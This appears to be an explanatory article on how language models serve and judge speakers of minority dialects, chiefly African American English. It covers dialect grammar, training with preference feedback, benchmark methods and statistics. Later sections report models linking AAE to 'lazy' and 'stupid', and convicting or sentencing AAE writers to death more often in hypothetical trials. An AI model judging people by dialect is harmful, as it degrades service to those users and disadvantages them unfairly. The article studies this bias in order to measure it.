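# Under-representation of minority dialects and viewpoints in language models and preference aggregation

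## What under-representation means and how a language model is built

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model under-represents a group of people when it works less well for them, produces harsher judgements of them, or reflects their language and opinions less than other people's. Research has concentrated on dialects and viewpoints, but it also covers preference aggregation, in which developers combine many people's conflicting judgements of a model's answers into one standard for training it.

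### One sentence in two dialects

"She be telling people she eight" is a sentence in African American English (AAE). In Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, this is "She is always telling people she is eight." Both versions appear in *Uses of the habitual marker*, an entry in APiCS Online, a database of language structures. The example comes from the linguist Lisa Green's 2002 book on AAE. Two texts with the same meaning in different dialects form a matched pair.

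The "be" in the AAE sentence and the missing "is" before "eight" are both grammatical in AAE, though someone who knows only SAE will probably see them as mistakes. The "be" marks a habit. In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, the linguist John Rickford (1997) contrasts "He runnin", which means that he is running now, with "He be runnin", which means that he usually is. SAE has no verb form for that difference and needs a word like "usually". Habitual "be" also has limits. APiCS Online's *African American English*, a survey of the grammar, explains that speakers can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because churches generally put them there, but cannot say it of one particular pool, because its location doesn't change.

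The missing "is" follows rules too. According to Pullum (1997), in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language*, speakers can leave the verb out only in the present tense, and only when it carries no stress, no negation and no habitual meaning. Russian and Hungarian have a very similar rule. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, had earlier found a parallel in recordings from Harlem. Where SAE speakers can shorten "is" to "'s", AAE speakers can drop it, and where SAE speakers cannot shorten it, AAE speakers keep it. Labov thought this held without exception, but course slides from CSLI Publications (2003) give a counterexample, the AAE question "How old you think his baby", which drops an "is" that SAE speakers would have to pronounce in full. The example also breaks Pullum's condition that speakers must keep the verb at the end of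 a phrase. Linguists in this debate still disagree about the details of the rule, but none of them thinks the speakers are being careless. Labov also found that every speaker in the study sometimes kept the verb where the rule allowed dropping it, so a text can be AAE without showing every feature of AAE.

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and sounds, shared by a community. Everyone speaks at least one, as Rickford points out, and SAE is also a dialect. Slang is narrower, a small stock of mostly short-lived words. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called AAE (also known as Ebonics) "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The society added that the line between a dialect and a language is mostly social and political. For example, Swedish and Norwegian are considered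 separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while varieties of Chinese are called dialects although their speakers often cannot.

A variety is standard because of its position in society. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, describes standard dialects as the ones that governments and schools favour, which gives their speakers better economic chances. Pullum calls it an accident of history that AAE is not the standard in the United States. Researchers also disagree about names. Many write African American Vernacular English, but Deas, Grieser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, prefer African American Language. They call the standard variety White Mainstream English because "standard" suggests that other varieties fall short. By their definition, many but not all African Americans speak AAE, as do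 some other people.

Matched pairs are useful for testing because both halves have the same meaning, so if a model responds differently to them, the difference must come from the wording. This reasoning depends on how well the pairs match, and good matches take work to produce. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, paid online workers to rewrite AAE Twitter posts in SAE, which gave 2,019 pairs. Native AAE speakers reviewed 156 of the pairs and judged that 90% kept the original intent. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite SAE test questions in AAE. For example, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". The writers could also add conversational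 filler to make a question sound natural, so some of these pairs differ in length and tone as well as grammar.

A viewpoint is an opinion or value judgement on a matter where people can disagree without anyone having the facts wrong, such as how much adult children owe their parents or whether a government should restrict abortion. Changing a text's viewpoint changes its meaning, so researchers can't make matched pairs for viewpoints and have to compare a model's answers with those of groups of people. Dialect and viewpoint overlap in real text, since people who share a dialect often also share topics and concerns. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses some AAE and SAE texts with matching meanings and some without. The matched texts are better evidence that the dialect itself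 makes the difference, though they are less realistic.

### What it means to be represented

People who say that a model "represents" a group can mean different things. They may mean that the training data (the text that developers collected) includes enough of the group's writing. They may mean that the model treats the group equally, serving its members as well as anyone else and judging them no more harshly. Or they may mean that the group's preferences influence how the model behaves.

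Adding more text in a dialect might not fix the other kinds of under-representation. When the school board in Oakland, California, proposed in 1996 to recognise AAE in its classrooms, newspaper columnists responded with weeks of ridicule, much of which Pullum collected. A dataset that includes both AAE and those columns contains contempt for the dialect as well as the dialect itself. A model could also answer questions in AAE well even if no AAE speaker had any influence on what counts as a good answer. Deas and colleagues warn that better handling of AAE could even harm its speakers, by making it easier for police to monitor the people who write it.

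Giving people a say does not settle whether a model should lay out several views, choose a compromise, or express each view in proportion to its support.

### Who counts as a minority

"Minority" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a group is few in number, low in status, or scarce among the people who give feedback on a model, and any one of these can be true without the others.

AAE is a minority dialect mainly because institutions treat it as inferior. It has many speakers, around 33 million worldwide according to Lin and colleagues. Economists, by contrast, make up a tiny share of any population, but they write textbooks and newspaper columns, so their opinions are probably not hard to find in training text.

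Scarcity among the people who give feedback is the easiest kind to overlook. Suppose a company recruits people to rate its model's answers through an online labour platform, and few retired people work there. Older people will then have little say in the model's behaviour, however numerous they are in the country. The same could happen to religious people if the raters are mostly secular. Both groups are large and neither fits the usual picture of a minority, yet a model can under-represent them. Before claiming that a model fails "minorities", it helps to specify which population the group is a small part of.

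### The harm it can do

One kind of harm is lower quality of service, where the model misunderstands a question, gives a worse answer, or takes more attempts to get it right. People also misread dialects. Rickford asked 25 Black and 25 white Americans whether the woman in the AAE sentence "She BIN married", with stress on "BIN", was still married. The correct answer is yes, as the sentence means she has been married for a long time and still is. Twenty-three of the Black respondents and eight of the white respondents got this right. A chatbot that made the same error in a conversation about benefits or medical history could do real damage. Speakers can often avoid such errors by rewriting their questions in SAE, but Lin and colleagues count that as part of the unfairness, since other users can write as they like.

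Harm in allocation happens when people use a model to help distribute jobs, housing, loans or legal penalties, and a group gets an unfair share. Human decisions already show this pattern. Hofmann and colleagues cite research in which callers who sounded Black or Chicano had less success getting appointments to see housing in mostly white areas. In an experiment they also cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE rather than SAE. An employer or court that relies on a model has reason to check whether the model makes the same associations.

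The remaining kind, which researchers usually call representational harm, concerns how a model portrays a group. For example, a model may describe the group's members in stereotypes or crudely imitate their dialect. This counts as harm even if nobody loses a job because of it, although Deas and colleagues argue that stereotyped imitations of AAE add to the prejudice that makes people lose jobs elsewhere.

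Deas and colleagues treat poor service as a kind of unfair allocation, because they see the model as a resource that some people get less out of. That is reasonable, but separating the two is useful in practice because they require different tests, and a model could pass one and fail the other. A researcher measures service by giving the model tasks in two dialects and counting correct answers, and measures allocation by having the model make decisions about people.

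### How developers make a model

**Collecting and filtering text.** Developers begin with an enormous collection of text. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, this meant books, Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. AAE has mostly been a spoken dialect, though Groenwold and colleagues credit social media with bringing more of it into writing. Rickford notes that its distinctive features are more common in casual conversation than in formal settings or in writing. Even before filtering, a collection of written text will therefore contain less AAE than a recording of the country's conversations would. Developers then remove some pages, typically duplicates, spam, and text that looks offensive or badly written. A filter that selects for edited prose may also remove AAE sentences such as "She be telling people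 she eight."

**Splitting text into tokens.** A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. A program starts with the text as single bytes (roughly, single characters), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and merges it into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent spellings end up as whole tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In Elle's example, "building" might be one token while "buildin'" takes three: "build", "in" and the apostrophe. Extra tokens give the model more to process, and companies often charge by the token.

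**Pre-training.** The model next learns to predict each token in the collection from the ones before it. At every position it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats the process many times. Because training aims to lower the average penalty across the whole collection, the kinds of writing that fill most of it have the most influence on the weights. A model trained on little AAE may well give "telling" a low probability after "She be".

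**Collecting preference comparisons.** After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and Deas and colleagues point out that these examples carry the culture and values of the people who supply them. Developers then show people, called annotators, a prompt and two responses and ask them to pick the better one. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing mother into a nursing home. One response stresses duty to family, and the other stresses the user's own life and health. Two sensible annotators may well choose differently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct answer. They also stress that only a few people judge a few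 responses to a few prompts, yet the result has to serve for all other people, prompts and responses.

**Fitting a reward model.** No company can pay people to judge every response a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each response a single score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores. For the nursing-home prompt, each response gets one score for everybody, so the scores don't record that people who value family duty preferred one response and people who value independence preferred the other.

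**Training the policy.** The last step in this sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This changes the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses to a prompt. Developers add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started, and they choose its strength. This choice matters a good deal for minority views because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability if the penalty is weak. The model might almost never give the family-duty answer, even if that answer scores only slightly lower.

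Some methods vary this recipe. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, developers write down principles, and a model's judgements under those principles replace many of the human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues doubt that this avoids disagreement, because people still have to agree on the principles and on what to do when two of them conflict.

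## Testing whether a model works as well for speakers of a dialect

Testers can check whether a finished model serves AAE speakers as well as SAE speakers without knowing how its developers trained it. They start with matched pairs, each containing an AAE and an SAE version of the same question, and use tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. They give the model both versions under the same conditions and compare the two answers in each pair. This measures quality of service, not how the model judges the person asking.

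### Getting matched pairs

The most natural pairs come from native speakers who rewrite test questions in their own dialect, because they change the phrasing as well as the grammar. In Lin and colleagues' data, "up" was one of the five words that best separated the AAE questions from the SAE originals. Writers had replaced phrases like "encode the answer" with ones like "wrap it up", which no list of AAE grammar rules would have produced.

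People who freely rewrite questions in a dialect sometimes change the meaning too. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) recruited native speakers and long-term residents from six regions, required them to pass a qualifying round, and had two reviewers check each rewrite. Of the 2,400 rewrites, 72.1% were rated as fully keeping the meaning, 21.4% as partly keeping it and 6.5% as losing it. Only 58.4% were rated as fully authentic dialect. A wrong answer to a question whose meaning has changed doesn't show that the model handles the dialect badly, so other speakers should compare each rewrite with the original before anyone uses the pair. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has wording that could be reused for this check. Annotators said whether two versions had the same meaning, partly the same meaning or a changed one, and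 separately whether they or someone they knew might actually say the AAE version.

Crowd workers are cheaper, but they usually aren't trained in linguistics and may not speak the dialect. Groenwold and colleagues used them to turn AAE tweets into SAE. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that the resulting pairs differ in formality and swearing as well as dialect. Workers were instructed to fix punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. They also cut swear words they had been told to keep, and in over 10% of cases the AAE tweet had more swearing than its SAE partner. One tweet telling someone to "swerve" (go away) became "I would request you that you stop". If a model responds differently to those two, the reason could be politeness rather than dialect. Formality can affect accuracy as well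 as tone. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, found that the success rate of an assistant running on gpt-5.6-terra was 13.9 percentage points lower when users phrased their requests formally.

The third option is a program that applies grammar rules. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) built the best-known one, Multi-VALUE, from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded how common each of 235 grammatical features is in different varieties of English. The program works out the grammatical role of each word in an SAE sentence, finds the places where a dialect's rules could apply, and rewrites them. It always applies features that eWAVE lists as obligatory, but applies moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time. With the rules for AAE, "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying". Multi-VALUE covers 189 features and 50 dialects,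 so a tester can convert thousands of questions almost for free, or switch on one rule at a time to see its effect.

The individual rules are fairly reliable. Speakers checked 92 of them and accepted each one more than 81% of the time. But a single question can contain several changes, and the acceptance rate for whole questions was 82.7% in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. Only one of the 72 speakers spoke urban AAE. *VALUE* (2022), an earlier project with 11 rules for AAE alone, provides better evidence for that dialect. Three people judged each of its 2,556 sentence pairs, and the majority approved nearly every change, though the judges were unanimous less often.

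A rule can produce a grammatical sentence that nobody would write. In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists to re-rate eWAVE's features, and the new ratings agreed with the database on only 34% of them. Another tool that uses eWAVE gave Irish English the pronoun "thou", which Irish annotators called archaic. The database also leaves out spelling and vocabulary, so a rule-made Irish question about a linen closet won't mention a "hot press". Adding too many dialect grammar features probably makes a test harder, while leaving out vocabulary probably makes it easier. For AAE, the missing vocabulary seems to have the larger effect. When Lin and colleagues converted their SAE questions by rule, scores fell less than they did with the speakers' own rewrites, even at the highest density of AAE features. Rule-made pairs are good for a first scan and for isolating one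 feature, but a claim about how well a model serves real speakers requires pairs that speakers wrote.

### Choosing tasks and running both versions

A task can reveal a gap between dialects only if the model scores well above chance in the standard dialect. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini school science questions, and it got 97.7% right in SAE and 97.0% in AAE. The small model Gemma 2B got 34.1% and 34.2% on the much harder MMLU exam questions. Guessing would give about 25%, so Gemma's scores mostly show that it could not do the task in either dialect.

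The tasks should also resemble what people use the model for. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, by asking it questions as a customer would, a method that needs no special access. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects of English, and typos widened the gap.

Both versions of a prompt should go to the same release of the model with the same instructions. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so Lin and colleagues and Tran and colleagues minimized this randomness, while Chen and colleagues ran each tool-using task three times and averaged the results.

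A plain SAE paraphrase of each question is also a useful control. Any rewording will change some answers, so without the paraphrases, a drop in accuracy on the dialect versions could be due to rewording alone. Chen and colleagues used such paraphrases with 400 questions about the contents of people's email. The paraphrases changed accuracy by at most half a point, while versions converted by rule into four other varieties of English lowered it by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

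### Comparing the answers pair by pair

Suppose a tester runs 300 pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in SAE** | 220 | 20 |
| **Wrong in SAE** | 11 | 49 |

The model got 240 questions right in SAE (80%) and 231 in the dialect (77%), so the gap is 3 points. The 269 pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong say nothing about which version is harder. The evidence is in the other 31, which statisticians call discordant. If dialect made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

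(20 − 11)² / (20 + 11) = 81 / 31 ≈ 2.61

A statistic of 2.61 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, which means a split at least this uneven would turn up about 11% of the time if the dialect made no difference. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so this result doesn't establish a gap. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the result is also consistent with a 6-point gap, which would matter a good deal to users.

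With 1,200 pairs and the same rates, the discordant pairs split 80 to 44. The gap is still 3 points, but the statistic is 36² / 124 ≈ 10.45, with a p-value of about 0.001, and the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 4.8 points. Pairing does much of the work here. If the tester treated the 1,200 SAE answers and the 1,200 dialect answers as two unrelated samples, the same 3 points would give a p-value of about 0.07. (For small samples there is an exact version of McNemar's test, which gives about 0.15 for the 20–11 split.)

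Someone who tests many models or dialects will get some small p-values by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold for significance as the number of comparisons grows. Chen and colleagues report uncorrected p-values for dozens of comparisons, so their borderline results are less reliable.

A gap in points can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio instead, the dialect score divided by the standard score. A fall from 80% to 72% and a fall from 40% to 32% are both 8 points, but the ratios are 0.90 and 0.80. The ratio doesn't show how high either score is, so it makes sense to report both scores with it.

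### What tests in English have found

The most careful test of models on AAE is ReDial, Lin and colleagues' set of speaker-written questions. It has 1,216 pairs, each made up of a question from one of seven existing benchmarks and its AAE rewrite. The questions cover coding, logic and maths, as well as planning problems that combine these skills (for example, working out how long a job takes when some steps can happen at the same time). AAE speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the coding questions. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

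Lin and colleagues tested models from five families in late 2024. Their average pass rate was 59.7% in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and that of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%.

The 240 planning problems account for roughly four fifths of GPT-4o's total loss. Its score on them dropped from 78.3% to 31.2% in AAE. When the prompt told it to think step by step, its AAE planning score rose to 66.2% and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. So a large part of the original gap came from how GPT-4o approached planning problems, and it could understand many of the questions it had failed. Telling models to restate the question in SAE before answering also helped, but AAE scores stayed below the ordinary SAE level, and the answers became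 longer and more expensive.

Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the drop. Lin and colleagues added typos to the SAE questions until the models assigned them as low a probability as the AAE text, and the larger models still did worse on AAE. Some errors came from specific misreadings. For example, GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark and missed the instruction to use that name.

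Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to look for the grammatical features behind such errors. They converted three sets of multiple-choice questions into six dialects, left the answer options in SAE, and tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. They report that accuracy fell by up to 20%, but that figure covers only questions a model had answered correctly in SAE, so it ignores answers that went from wrong to right. In the worked example above, the same method would give a loss of 8.3% (20 out of 240), where the real gap is 3 points. On MMLU in AAE, Gemma lost 15.6% of its correct answers, yet its overall accuracy did not fall, presumably because it was guessing on many questions and the rewording changed its guesses.

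The overall drops are smaller but mostly remain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, accuracy was 1.9 to 3.6 points lower in AAE and 3.1 to 5.6 points lower in Singaporean English, depending on the model. These figures don't compare exactly the same questions, because the SAE averages include questions that the program left unchanged in the dialect. For Chicano English, the program changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini's reported 6.1-point drop on MMLU in Chicano English must come partly from comparing different questions, since the model lost only 4.8% of its correct answers.

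Pan and colleagues then applied one rule at a time. Three rules caused much of the drop in accuracy: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "It's some food in the fridge"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". On questions where one of these rules could apply and the model had answered correctly in SAE, that rule alone produced at least 45% of the loss that came from applying all the dialect's rules. For AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, it produced 64% to 85%. This is useful to developers because training on a few constructions might help speakers of several dialects at once. But it doesn't show that these three rules cause most of the trouble real speakers have, because many questions contain nothing the rules would change, and text generated by rules leaves out the phrasing that also mattered in ReDial.

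All of these models are now old, but *The Dialect Tax* still finds a dialect gap in newer ones. So do Chen and colleagues, who tested three models on email tasks in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. On the email questions, gpt-5.6-terra scored 92.8% with the original wording and a few points lower in every variety. The right email was usually still in its context, so most of the loss came from how it used the email. On a harder test, which required carrying out requests with software tools, it lost 14.7 points in Indian English and nothing in Black South African English. That test has only 50 conversations, so 14.7 points is about seven of them.

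The strongest model in the study, gpt-5.6-terra, had a significant drop in six of eight dialect comparisons. Kimi-K2.6 had no significant drops, although it started from lower scores. Chen and colleagues set Multi-VALUE to insert as many dialect features as it could and call the result a deliberate worst case, so these numbers don't estimate what an ordinary Indian or Nigerian user would experience.

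### Dialects of other languages

Tran and colleagues built their Vietnamese test from 400 items in the standard written language, which is close to the speech of the north. For each item, a model has to name the emotion in a post, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or answer questions about a passage. Averaged over ten models, scores were 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions. Reviewers judged that more than 2.8% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning, so the drop on its own would be weak evidence that models handle the dialect worse, unless the later adjudication repaired most of the bad rewrites.

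The differences between regions are more convincing. Models scored 0.4 points higher on northern rewrites than on the standard text, but 4.7 and 6.2 points lower on rewrites from two areas of central Vietnam. The worst results came when a model had to find an answer in a passage. Only the question was in dialect, so the model had to connect a regional word with a standard word in the passage. The same thing happens when someone uses their own dialect to ask about an official document. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average. The other nine were small open models, some of which lost around 10 points in the worst-affected region.

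Tests of Arabic dialects usually compare them with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DialectalArabicMMLU*, tested 19 open models on exam questions that people had translated into Arabic dialects, and found that performance varied substantially between dialects. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) finds most models more accurate in the standard variety but describes the gap as "not drastic". Dialects also differ in prestige. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), almost all models did better in a prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic than in a less prestigious one, though often by a small margin. An average over "Arabic dialects" or "Vietnamese dialects" can therefore hide the group of speakers for whom the model works worst.

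### What the model writes

A model can understand a dialect and still write it badly or not at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, was best at identifying five AAE features, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When writing the next turn of the conversation, it used the least AAE of the three set-ups tested, and all three used less than the speakers did.

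In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write imitation AAE interviews and tweets, then compared how often seven grammatical features appeared in these and in real ones. In the real interviews, speakers used habitual "be" in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 13.5 for Llama 3, 11 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Gemma 2. Models also overused some features. Gemma used "ain't" in 254 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 85 for speakers and fewer than one for GPT-4o-mini. In the tweets, GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" about twice as often as people did.

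A low count of AAE features in the interviews isn't clearly an error, because the prompt only told the model to speak as an African American from a particular city, and not all African Americans speak AAE. The prompt for tweets did name the dialect. The automatic counts are also less certain than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report 99% accuracy for their habitual "be" detector, but the feature is so rare that a detector that never found it would also score over 99%.

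They also read ten of the imitation interviews from each model. Absent fathers, gangs and poverty came up often, with basketball or the army as the way out, and the tone was frequently upbeat. This is a representational harm that counting grammatical features would not detect.

It is unclear whether a chatbot should write more AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower when their replies contained more AAE. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues thought models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in their own replies, depending on the dialect. Testers should therefore score comprehension and style separately and not treat a reply in SAE as a failure.

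When a user does want text in their own variety, the model may produce a different variety that has the same name. About 120 million people speak Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin. The BBC's pidgin news service uses West African Pidgin English, which differs from Naija in word order and vocabulary. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two statistically and in translation experiments, and concluded that generative AI works only in the BBC's variety. Giving the models a few examples of Naija was not enough to correct this. A tester who took "pidgin" text from news sites would have missed the problem, because the test would have used the variety the models already worked in.

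Rewriting tools can also remove dialect from a user's own text. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, compiled 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, such as "do the needful" and the particle "lah". They had five open models rewrite 1,490 emails, posts and news articles, some of them American. When told to make the text "more professional and grammatically correct", the models removed 53% of these expressions. They removed 71.5% of those that convey politeness or social position, such as "Respected sir", which became "Hello", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary.

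The paper's main figure is much lower, an average erasure rate of 10.26%. The sample sizes in its statistical tests suggest that this average includes the many texts that contained no such expressions, so 53% better describes what happens to someone who uses them. However, the list has no American expressions, so the experiment can't show whether the models would remove informal American phrases less often. A request for professional prose also invites some changes in any variety. Navneet and colleagues relied on automatic checks and did not ask speakers of the three varieties what they thought of the rewrites.

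Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average erasure rate by 29%. Some of that improvement was superficial, because with the instruction Mistral 7B more often kept a word like "kindly" but lost the deference it carries in Indian English. Qwen3-8B erased the least of the five models, but its rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals. Comparisons of such tools should therefore check whether the rewrites keep the original meaning as well as the regional expressions.

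## Testing whether a model judges people by their dialect

A model could answer questions equally well in AAE and SAE and still judge people who write in AAE more harshly. Accuracy tests would miss this because a judgement of a stranger's intelligence based only on a tweet can't be marked right or wrong. Testers instead give the model a matched pair of texts, one in each dialect, and compare what it predicts about the two writers.

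### How matched guise probing works

The matched guise experiment began as a way to study people. One speaker records the same words in two languages or dialects, and listeners, who assume they are hearing two people, rate each recording for traits such as intelligence. The voice and the message are the same, so any difference in ratings has to come from the language variety. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues published an early example, *Evaluational reactions to spoken languages*, in 1960.

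In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing. The tester puts an AAE text, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", into an unfinished sentence like "a person who says … tends to be" and records the probability that the model gives to a trait word, such as "lazy", as the next word. The tester then repeats this with the SAE version, changing nothing else. The prompt never mentions race or dialect.

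The score for a trait word is the average, over all n pairs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

q = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(word | AAE text) / P(word | SAE text) ]

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after one AAE text and 0.002 after its SAE partner. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If a second pair gives 0.003 after both texts, its logarithm is 0, and the average score is about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE, and a negative score means more with SAE. Small changes in the prompt can shift the probabilities unpredictably, so testers repeat the procedure with several wordings.

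Chatbots often refuse to answer when asked directly what they think of a writer, and the tricks that get around a refusal can change the behaviour under test. The explanations that models give for their answers are also often unreliable. Measuring the model's word probabilities avoids these problems, but companies don't always provide them. OpenAI's interface didn't give access to many of the probabilities that Hofmann and colleagues needed for GPT-4, so they had to modify some experiments and leave GPT-4 out of others. A ratio of probabilities also doesn't show how likely a word was to begin with. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gets the same score as a rise from 10% to 20%, although a user would almost never see the word in the first case.

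### Old stereotypes in language models

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used Groenwold and colleagues' Twitter pairs, along with 2,000 unpaired AAE and SAE tweets. The results were similar for paired and unpaired tweets.

The trait words come from a series of surveys known as the Princeton Trilogy. In 1933, researchers gave a hundred college students a list of adjectives and asked which five best described particular ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the survey in 1951 and 1969, and a later version followed in 2012. The answers about African Americans became more favourable over the years.

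The models' associations with AAE were closest to the students' 1933 answers and barely matched those from 2012. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The students had chosen some positive words too, such as "musical" and "religious", whereas the models' other top words were negative, such as "dirty" and "rude".

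Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in experiments. This is harder to establish than the overlap in content, because the students chose adjectives they thought described a group, while the probing score identifies the adjectives that best separate AAE from SAE, even if they are improbable after both. Some students may also have held back their harshest opinions.

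A comparison within the models is more convincing. When the prompts contained the words "Black" or "white" instead of tweets, the associations were much more favourable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top five adjectives for Black people were all positive, including "brilliant", while the top five for AAE were all negative. Researchers call associations with a named race overt and associations with a dialect covert. Both tests used the same adjectives and the same kind of score, so a difference between human surveys and model probabilities can't explain the gap.

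### Dialect or informality?

The harsh adjectives could be a response to casual writing. Harvey and colleagues pointed out that the SAE tweets in these pairs are more formal and contain less swearing. A model that associates "rude" with an AAE tweet may be responding to a swear word. It may also be inferring the setting, for example that the writer is joking with friends. That inference could lower the score for "sophisticated", though it is harder to see why it would raise the score for "stupid".

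Hofmann and colleagues checked whether models react badly to every dialect, or to any departure from SAE. They ran the probe on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on text with random noise added, and concluded that neither explanation could account for the results. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be", a missing "is", and "finna" for something about to happen. All eight evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

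Informality alone poorly explains the results for habitual "be" and "finna", which are distinctive of AAE. It better explains the results for "ain't" and spellings like "feelin", since many other Americans use both in casual writing. A more direct control would pair each AAE tweet with an equally casual SAE tweet that has the same swearing and abbreviations.

Twitter is also an unusual source. Hofmann and colleagues defend using it because it is rich in AAE and some hiring software already analyses applicants' social media posts. The tests with unpaired tweets come closer to that use, because real applicants write about different things. They are weaker evidence of how a model treats cover letters, which an AAE speaker might well write in SAE, so a tester interested in that question should use actual letters.

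### Jobs and verdicts

To test whether the associations carry over into decisions, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. On average, the models were slightly less likely to associate these occupations with AAE speakers than with SAE speakers. The average score was −0.046, which corresponds to a probability about 4.5% lower after AAE, assuming natural logarithms. The occupations least associated with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the strength of association with AAE accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

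Two further experiments used imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with AAE tweets and 62.1% with SAE tweets. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. The conviction experiment left out T5 because its vocabulary lacks the words "convicted" and "acquitted". In the death-penalty experiment, the smaller of two middle-sized T5 versions was the only model that didn't choose death more often with AAE.

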